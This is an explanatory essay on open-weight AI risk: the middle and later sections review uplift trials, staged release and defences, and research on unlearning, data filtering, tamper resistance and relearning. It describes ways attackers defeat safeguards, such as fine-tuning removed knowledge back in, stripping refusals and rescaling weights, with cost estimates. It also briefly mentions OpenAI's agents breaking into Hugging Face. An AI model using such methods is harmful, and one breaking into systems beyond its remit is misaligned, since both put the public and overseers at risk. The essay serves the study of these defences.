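*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, the largest of its kind, of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the science. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

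The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models that did very well on biology exams did not measurably help novices finish the work, which supports critics who say such exams overstate the danger. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Those with AI often got wrong genetic sequences and materials from it, and lost some confidence in it over the weeks.

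With only nine successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

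Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. After seeing the results, the team added a statistical model combining all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

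Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They studied novices, who may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. They excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, so even the successful participants did not show they could carry out such a project alone. The models also date from mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it is little evidence of what later models can do.

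### The case for defenders

Supporters of open weights also consider the harm that open models may prevent. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. More than 70 had signed by the time CBS News described it, and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days although they mostly offer closed-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not join.

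The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and fix them. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The companies want protections that address "real and demonstrated harms".

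Hugging Face's use of open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents is a good example of what the signatories mean. Filtering hacking knowledge out of open models might have left the company without that option. However, many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open models, and the letter contains no measurements of risk and doesn't mention removing hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI signed it while promoting data filtering, so a developer can consistently support open releases and filtering.

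The argument also works better in cybersecurity than in biology. In his reply to the letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected that companies can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, whereas defences against a new virus take years. And asking for demonstrated harm before acting is more reasonable when developers can recall a product.

### A baseline that keeps moving

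An assessment of marginal risk describes the situation when it is made. Closed-weight models then improve, and open-weight models follow them after a delay.

Estimates of that delay have become shorter. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at around a year and a half in a comment cited by NTIA, which advised the US government to track the delay. The following year, O'Brien and colleagues estimated it at six to twelve months. For cybersecurity, the British AI Security Institute put the delay at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The three groups' figures aren't directly comparable, because each group measured different abilities in its own way. But the institute's two estimates suggest that the delay in cybersecurity has shortened by a few months.

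The older evidence goes out of date quickly, even if open-weight models trail closed-weight ones by six to twelve months. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed-weight model released in July 2025, as High risk in biology. With that lag, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were also closed-weight, and by the same estimate people could download models of about equal ability by the summer of 2026. Wallace and colleagues had written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods, including ways to stop people training a model for certain tasks.

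Judgements of added risk can change a great deal, and cybersecurity is an example. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated flaw-finding as low, and they knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models for it. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps.

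K3 was therefore well behind the best closed-weight models, and the simulation had no defenders. The institute still judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. Its safeguards did not block the work. A small business with an old server has more reason to care about what K3 can do in absolute terms than about how it compares with the frontier.

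Comparing each release only with the last also lets small increases in risk add up. Suppose the best available open model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and a developer releases one that scores 65. The next developer compares its model with that one and releases a model that scores 70. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only five points, but after four releases attackers have a model that scores 80. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

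Nobody can reverse an open-weight release. A model that was hard to misuse in 2025 may be easier to misuse in 2028, when attackers have better software and training methods. Most attackers in 2028 would presumably prefer a newer model, so permanence matters less for older releases. It matters most for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because attackers have no equivalent to download instead. NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released models with dangerous abilities.

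### Unfiltered substitutes

The same reasoning limits the benefit of removal. An attacker can choose any model on the internet, so filtering one helps only if the others are less capable. Take again an open model that scores 60 and a new one that would score 65, and suppose that filtering would cut the new model's score to 40. Although that is a drop of 25 points, attackers would use the older model instead and lose only five.

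Removing hazardous knowledge can therefore never prevent more harm than the unfiltered release would have added. For gpt-oss in August 2025, the added harm would have been small because R1 and other open models were about as capable in biology. Filtering a model well ahead of other open models would deny attackers much more, but releasing such a model is also hardest to defend on grounds of marginal risk. Whether removal is worthwhile depends heavily on how capable a model is compared with those people can already download.

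The calculation changes if most leading developers filter. New models could then keep improving at other work while the best unfiltered one stayed at 60, and attackers would have to use an ageing model or pay to add the missing knowledge. But each developer can still correctly say that its own filter makes little difference while others don't filter. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can reveal a need for coordination but cannot bring it about. The coordination would have to be international. K3, which outperformed the other open-weight models in the British and American cyber tests, came from Beijing, so filtering by American developers would not have changed the knowledge it contained.

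## The view that no change to the weights is enough

Some people who agree that refusals fail still wouldn't rely on filtering hazardous knowledge out of open-weight models, even if every leading developer, in China as well as the United States, did it. An attacker could train the missing knowledge back in, or give the model the relevant documents while it runs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but add that researchers have not yet established which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure of having removed the right texts. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

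The need to keep a model useful also limits how much a developer can remove. Stephen Casper, who worked on filtering with O'Brien, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a model able to help with legitimate virology experiments could probably also help someone create harmful pathogens. He still recommends filtering out a lot of research related to biohazards, though he thinks this makes a model somewhat less useful.

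Somebody could also restore the removed knowledge and share the altered copy, as people already do with models stripped of their refusals. However, many hobbyists strip refusals because many harmless users dislike them, whereas few people would pay to teach a model virology and then give it away. A group planning an attack would still need only its own copy.

Some people who find removal inadequate conclude that developers should keep the weights of the most capable models private, at least for a while. Others conclude that developers can publish them if society builds its main defences elsewhere, for example at the companies that make DNA to order.

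### Keeping the most capable weights private

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI. But they argued that some highly capable models likely to arrive soon could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not publish such models, at least initially. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access than the public has. They wrote two years before O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering, so they were not judging removal.

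Dario Amodei's reply to the July 2026 letter on open weights, which Anthropic published, does not make the same case, even though the company sells closed-weight models. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that barring American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the people who want to misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

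Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk, but wants testing to determine whether they do and whether developers can reduce it. He still thinks changing the weights could help, and mentions recent work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open weights safer.

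A mandatory test would presumably have to stop some releases to have any effect, so Amodei's proposal could lead a developer to withhold a particular model. But he does not ask developers to withhold all open weights. His other two measures, tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), mainly address a different danger. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks this would be just as dangerous whether or not the government published the weights.

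### Releasing a model in stages

Developers have several options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer might allow only vetted researchers to download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Or the developer could run a sandbox, a closed environment where outsiders can experiment with the model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to lead in setting the thresholds.

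| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer | Monitor users, block them and change the model | Outsiders can't study the model's internals |
| Sandbox | The developer or a trusted host | Watch experiments and end them | Somebody has to pay for it and decide who gets in |
| Approved download | Vetted researchers | Choose the recipients | A single leak makes the weights public |
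| Staged release | The public, after a delay | Test the model and change course before the last stage | Control ends once the weights are out |

Restricting downloads to approved users can be a weak safeguard. Meta offered the LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied, but they leaked in 2023. Stricter vetting and security rules would make a leak less likely, though the risk would still grow with each new recipient.

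Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, so the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or to selected users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. They treat a given level of ability as more dangerous in a downloadable model than in a hosted one, because the developer of a hosted model can still catch misuse. They also want developers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could produce, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

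Tse and colleagues say that whether a model falls above or below the threshold depends partly on how well the society that receives it can withstand harm, for instance through DNA screening and good cybersecurity. This makes sense for a product sold in one country but is harder to apply to a file that people anywhere can copy. A pandemic that started in a poorly protected country would spread to others, so a cautious developer would have to consider the weakest defences anywhere as well as those at home.

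Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. The company cited dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities could serve good and harmful ends, and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay like this gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop the release if the tests go badly. But once the weights are public, an attacker has the same file as after an immediate release.

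### Whether one developer's restraint helps

A developer that withholds a model doesn't stop its competitors from publishing a similar one. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed-weight Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the risk Anthropic warned about, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But the example shows that without a common standard, two companies can treat models of similar general ability very differently.

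The same is true of countries. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. Until such testing exists, withholding weights mostly delays public access to a model's abilities. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper estimated that open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so a frontier company that kept its weights private might delay access by about that long.

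The objection is weaker when few developers could build a comparable model. If only two or three companies were close to building a model with a dangerous ability, an agreement among them might delay its spread considerably. Removing hazardous knowledge also works poorly when other developers don't do the same, but a developer that filters its training data can still publish its model, so it gives up less by acting alone than one that withholds its weights.

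Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread the power to build, examine and govern AI beyond a few wealthy companies and countries. Open weights let people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect, and run them on site when sensitive data cannot leave. Özcan and colleagues concede that under their scheme some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments complicates the argument about power, because the model he fears most might be one that a state trains in secret, and publishing other models would not give the public access to it.

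Withholding weights would also hinder outside research. Some work on how models function internally requires access to the weights, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Open weights also let researchers check a developer's claims without its permission. Giving vetted researchers access to the weights could preserve much of this work, but the developer would choose its own examiners unless an independent body did the vetting.

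### Defences outside the model

RAND's strategy against pandemic-scale biological attacks places most of its defences outside the model. Steph Guerra described its four parts in the interview that RAND published:

- Limit attackers' access to information, through stronger safeguards in models and through managed access, which gives the most powerful tools and data only to legitimate users.
- Keep attackers from getting materials. In gene synthesis screening, for example, companies that make DNA and RNA to order check whether a requested sequence could be dangerous.
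- Detect misuse early through real-time monitoring.
- Respond quickly to an attack and identify who carried it out, in the hope of deterring others.

Publishing a model's weights weakens the first part, since the developer can no longer manage access, but the other three can work whichever model an attacker uses. Guerra would like safeguards that survive tampering but doubts whether researchers will ever achieve them. She also says closed-weight models are also subject to tampering, so a good strategy assumes people will get around any single measure.

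Several measures together can stop more attackers than one alone, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose safeguards in models stop half of would-be attackers, and DNA screening stops nine in ten of the rest. One in 20 gets past both. With screening alone, one in ten would get through, and with model safeguards alone, one in two would. In this example, a government with money for only one measure should choose screening.

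Real attackers differ in ability, however, and those who can defeat one safeguard are more likely to defeat the next. Guerra doesn't expect model safeguards to slow a sophisticated state weapons programme, though early detection and attribution might deter one. Screening also has a gap, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Like filtering, it works best when nearly everyone takes part.

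Websites where people find and download models can also provide a defence. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the benchmark on terrorist requests, opposes a ban on open models but wants stronger action on their distribution and evaluation, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. If websites took down stripped models, casual users would find them harder to get, but people who had already downloaded copies would still have them.

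The strongest objection to relying on outside defences is that they take a long time to build. Amodei's best-case example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, which he describes as taking several years. New open-weight models come out much faster than that. Outside defences also require action by governments, DNA suppliers and hospitals, which an AI developer doesn't control, whereas it can filter its training data on its own.

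*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his colleagues count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. He expects the model used in such an attack to be either open-weight or closed-weight with poor safeguards. His prediction would be a fairly weak test of the danger of open weights, because it rules out only a well-protected closed model.

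In the interview, Casper also says he thinks an open-weight model may match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 and cause a period of disruption, though not necessarily a permanent one. He sees credible risks of a major attack within months or a year or two, if not already, but he is less certain about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research. He says the aim of managing AI risk is to make catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure. Making them easier to endure requires defences outside the model, since no change to a model helps people recover from an attack.

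### Removal as one layer

Many advocates of removal agree that it isn't enough on its own. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as one layer of defence. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) lists carefully selecting training data as the first of several measures over a model's life. Tse and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues want more investment in unlearning.

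The disagreement is mostly about what a developer may do after filtering. An advocate of removal might publish a filtered model because restoring the knowledge would take an attacker a lot of work. Someone who favours withholding might keep the model private if an attacker who did that work could do enough harm. Someone who relies on outside defences might publish it even then, but would want DNA screening in place first.

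Graded release can combine these positions. Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, a filtered model that was still poor at dangerous biology after a serious attempt to retrain it could be placed in the green zone, when an unfiltered version would belong in the yellow one. A developer could then use filtering to qualify a model for open release, provided the testers tried as hard to retrain it as a real attacker would.

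## Does removed knowledge stay removed after fine-tuning?

The main technical dispute about removal is how hard an attacker must work to restore the removed knowledge. Researchers began with unlearning because a developer can apply it to a finished model for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, but it held up badly against attackers who had the weights. Researchers then turned to filtering, which did much better in its first extensive test. In 2026, however, researchers questioned how much of that success came from the missing knowledge.

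### Unlearning in a finished model

Li, Pan and colleagues published WMDP together with a method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Like their earlier method, CUT, it uses a forget set of hazardous texts and a retain set of ordinary ones. But RMU doesn't calculate a direction from novice and expert prompts. It picks a random direction at the start and keeps it. When the model processes a hazardous text, training pushes the activations at one layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation) a long way in that direction. For ordinary texts, training holds the activations where they were. The two parts of the loss are

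L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget texts,

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain texts,

where h(x) is the activation for a token x in the model during unlearning, h₀(x) is the activation in the original model, u is the random direction and c sets how far the activations should move.

The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every hazardous text, so the model answers questions on the subject badly. Li, Pan and colleagues used this method to bring WMDP scores close to the level of random guessing, with little loss of general ability. However, RMU alters only a few layers, so whatever the later layers learned is still in the weights, and an attacker who restores a meaningful signal can presumably use it again.

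Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced later in 2024, works in a similar way. It turns the activations for harmful texts at right angles to their original direction at several layers, so that they no longer carry the original signal. Some researchers combine it with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the activations during training to bring out suppressed behaviour, then trains the model not to show it.

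### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to prepare a model for the attack itself. Their method, TAR, applies the idea behind Henderson and colleagues' task blocking to much larger models and to hazardous knowledge. In an inner loop the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous texts, and in an outer loop adjusts the original weights in response. The method looks for weights θ that minimise

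λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over attacks of different kinds. L_TR is low when the model still does badly on hazardous material after the attack. L_retain is low when the model still does well on everything else before any attack. The two λ values set the balance between these aims.

Such training prepares a model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and repeatedly simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute. Later studies by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues of EleutherAI, these studies also found that TAR made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison partly because it required so much compute and was delicate to run.

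Other methods that developers apply after pretraining did no better. Most failed within a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and the best lasted for hundreds. The usual explanation is that these methods suppress the knowledge without removing it from the weights. Quick recovery alone doesn't prove this, since a capable model might instead learn the subject quickly from the attacker's texts.

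Fine-tuning on harmless text gives better evidence than fine-tuning on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model and then fine-tuned it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly stopped working. General articles could hardly have taught the model that much specialist virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model after circuit breaking.

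### Filtering before pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model that had never learned the hazardous material would resist fine-tuning for longer. To build a filter for the training data, the researchers had a language model list technical terms from about 15,000 of the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's forget set for biology. They kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to hazardous work. On labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A small classifier could then examine the flagged documents more closely. The researchers trained it on nearly 200,000 examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because hazardous facts also appear outside journals.

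The two main settings were a strong filter and a weak filter. In the main part of pretraining, both dropped every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents. In a final phase with more scientific text, the strong filter did the same and removed 9.4%, while the weak filter used the classifier and removed 5.0%.

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in the final one. The researchers measured biology knowledge in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test of 868 WMDP questions, which left out 405 that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The second was a harder version that didn't show the model the options and checked which of the four answers it rated the most probable continuation of the question. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, an exam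 covering 57 subjects, and with three tests of reading and common sense.

| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

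The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, it scored about 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Some knowledge may have passed through the filter, or the model may have been able to rule out implausible answers without that knowledge. The general scores changed by no more than two points.

None of these models knew very much. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size, scored 72.4%. Filtering might leave more hazardous knowledge in a model that knows more, because more hazardous documents could get past the filter in a larger training set.

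For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on two passes through the WMDP forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This gave the attacker a considerable advantage, because WMDP includes test questions based on papers in that set, and the papers contained some of the answers. The attack was also the longest of its kind that O'Brien and colleagues could find on a language model with more than a billion parameters. The longest earlier one they found ran for 3,000 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues had stopped at 500.

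The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on WikiText left their biology scores unchanged, which suggests they had no hidden knowledge to recover. But no model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with relevant documents in the prompt.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of pretraining. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

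Filtering doesn't seem to protect equally against every kind of unwanted behaviour. Other researchers had trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data without toxic and harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests, it was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered version. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents. A tendency to comply doesn't require particular facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

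### What the attack cost

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when training works backwards to adjust the weights. For the attack on the filtered models, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.0 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

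and for the pretraining run,

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

The attack therefore used about 1/1,800 of the computation that went into the model. O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure for pretraining, 3.1 × 10²², because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. Using that figure would make the attack's share slightly smaller.

The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or 34 chip-hours, while one pretraining run took about 15,600 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the attack cost about $100 and the pretraining run about $47,000.

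In this study, "resistant" means that filtering withstood an attack for longer than the other safeguards did, and almost anyone with the skill to run that attack could afford it. An attacker with $1,000 or $10,000 might still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount in absolute terms, and that somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

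O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good data to be the harder part for an attacker. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and from this they infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is a rough guess. It may be too high, because the $200,000 also covered writing the test questions, and the texts were existing scientific papers that only had to be selected. It may be too low, because WMDP deliberately avoids the most dangerous material, which would be harder to collect and check. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the harm a model could do after training on it.

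The attack also put back only a small part of what the filter had taken out. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter kept roughly 42 billion tokens out of the main part of pretraining, about 140 times as many as the attack used. Much of that text was harmless and removed by mistake, so an attacker wouldn't need all of it, but nobody knows how much they would need.

### Missing information and slow relearning

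Filtering is usually said to work because the information is missing from the weights, so an attacker has to put it back piece by piece. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that this explanation conflates what information the weights contain with how fast the model learns during further training, which are separate properties.

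A model with only two weights can show the difference. Suppose its output is the product a × b. If both weights are 1, the output is 1. If a is 10 and b is 0.1, the output is still 1, and nobody could tell the two versions apart by using them. But they learn at different speeds. In gradient descent, the basic method of training, each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the output. The effect of a depends on b, and the effect of b depends on a, so a step of size η changes the output by about

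η × (a² + b²).

This comes to 2η when both weights are 1 and about 100η when they are 10 and 0.1, so the same training has about fifty times the effect on the second model, even though both models contain the same information.

Language models contain many pairs of weight groups that affect the output only through their product. Anyone who has the weights can multiply one group in a pair by a number and divide the other by the same number, which takes one quick pass through the file and no training data. The model still gives the same answers, but the change may make an attacker's fine-tuning faster or slower.

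Rosati and colleagues conclude that no measure of the information in a released model can guarantee slow relearning. All equivalent versions of a model contain the same information, so a guarantee based on information would have to hold even for the version that learns fastest. They use an extreme example to prove that this version can learn very quickly. A model receives a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and should return the same number. It calculates a × x, and its developer releases it with a = 0, so it always returns 0 and contains no information about the right answer. Fine-tuning minimises the error ½(a − 1)². At a = 0 the slope of this error is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is right every time.

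A model whose training data was filtered to exclude papers on dangerous viruses has still learned English, chemistry and ordinary cell biology, all of which help it learn virology. Rosati and colleagues saw something similar in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that they trained to sort news stories. A pretrained copy with no training on two of the news categories learned to tell them apart in about 75 training steps, while a copy with random weights still couldn't after 1,000. Another copy, which had learned the categories and then unlearned them, took about 250 steps on average. In one run, rewriting that copy in an equivalent form cut the steps needed from 280 to 25.

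Relearning can also be slow even when the model still has the information. Rosati and colleagues trained small models on a block of target examples and varied where the block came in a longer stream of other text. The models generally took longer to recover the skill when the block came earlier, even though the examples were the same. A developer who measured only the speed of recovery might conclude that the later text had erased information it had only suppressed.

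### Testing the filtered models again

Rosati and colleagues then tested this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on 1,172 WMDP biology questions with their answers, then tested it on 100 held-out questions. They repeated this three times with the training questions in a different order. They also rewrote the filtered model in an equivalent form that learned faster, and the unfiltered model in one that learned more slowly.

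| Model | Score on the training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the questions used for training, the filtered model had been about 10 points behind the unfiltered one, and rewriting its weights closed the gap. These scores partly reflect memorised answers, so the new questions are a better test of what the model had learned. On those, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. In this comparison, more than half of the filtered model's advantage came from the form of its weights and could be removed with very little effort.

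The slower version of the unfiltered model scored lower than the original filtered one on new questions, although its training data included everything the filter would have removed. Slowing a model this way is no use as a safeguard, because an attacker could reverse the change as easily as a developer could make it. But the result means the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands is poor evidence of how much knowledge it lacks, unless the tester has also tried equivalent forms of the weights.

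Rosati and colleagues say in their introduction that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights were written. Their experiment can't support a claim that broad, and later in the paper they limit the conclusion to their own runs and the length of attack they tested. They also say that their result limits what can be guaranteed but not the usefulness of filtering, which may slow an attack in other ways.

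These numbers warrant caution. The attack was short and used exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps. With 100 test questions, a gap of six points is a difference of six questions, so the filtered model's remaining advantage could be close to zero or about twice as large. Rosati and colleagues also drew on the full set of WMDP questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had left out because models could answer them without knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, about the same as the filtered model achieved after fine-tuning in its original form, so the models probably learned in part how to pick correct answers without knowing the biology.

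The comparison was also uneven because Rosati and colleagues gave the filtered model a faster form but tested the unfiltered one only as released and in a slower form. With a faster form of its own, the unfiltered model might have regained its lead. That matters for judging whether filtering helps at all, but it matters less to an attacker, who only needs the filtered model to become good enough.

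The result mainly undermines the use of training steps as a measure of safety, including any claim that a filtered model is safe because it withstood 10,000 steps in one test. The argument for removal depends on attackers needing hazardous material to restore removed knowledge but not to strip out refusals, and the new experiment doesn't change that. Rewriting the weights changes how fast a model learns from the material, but the attacker still has to obtain it.

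### Suppression during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the hazardous documents that filtering removes as examples of what the model should not learn. The method pretrains a model on filtered data, and after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on those documents, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts them less well. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model's general abilities, but here ordinary pretraining continues between the ascent steps and repairs much of the damage. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

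Glarou and Jaggi used medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because even small models can learn measurable amounts of medicine and because biology, a closely related subject, let them check for unintended damage. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text and used the most medical quarter of that for suppression. Then they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model.

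| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering of individual medical words | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

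In the largest model, an attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo suppression as to undo filtering alone. The ratio was only 3 in the smallest model, so the advantage may continue to grow with model size. RMU showed no such trend and added less than 50% to the fine-tuning needed in every model. Suppression also increased errors on biology exam questions more than filtering alone did. The increase was roughly twice as large in the three smaller models and about a third larger in the largest, which had a milder form of suppression. General performance changed little.

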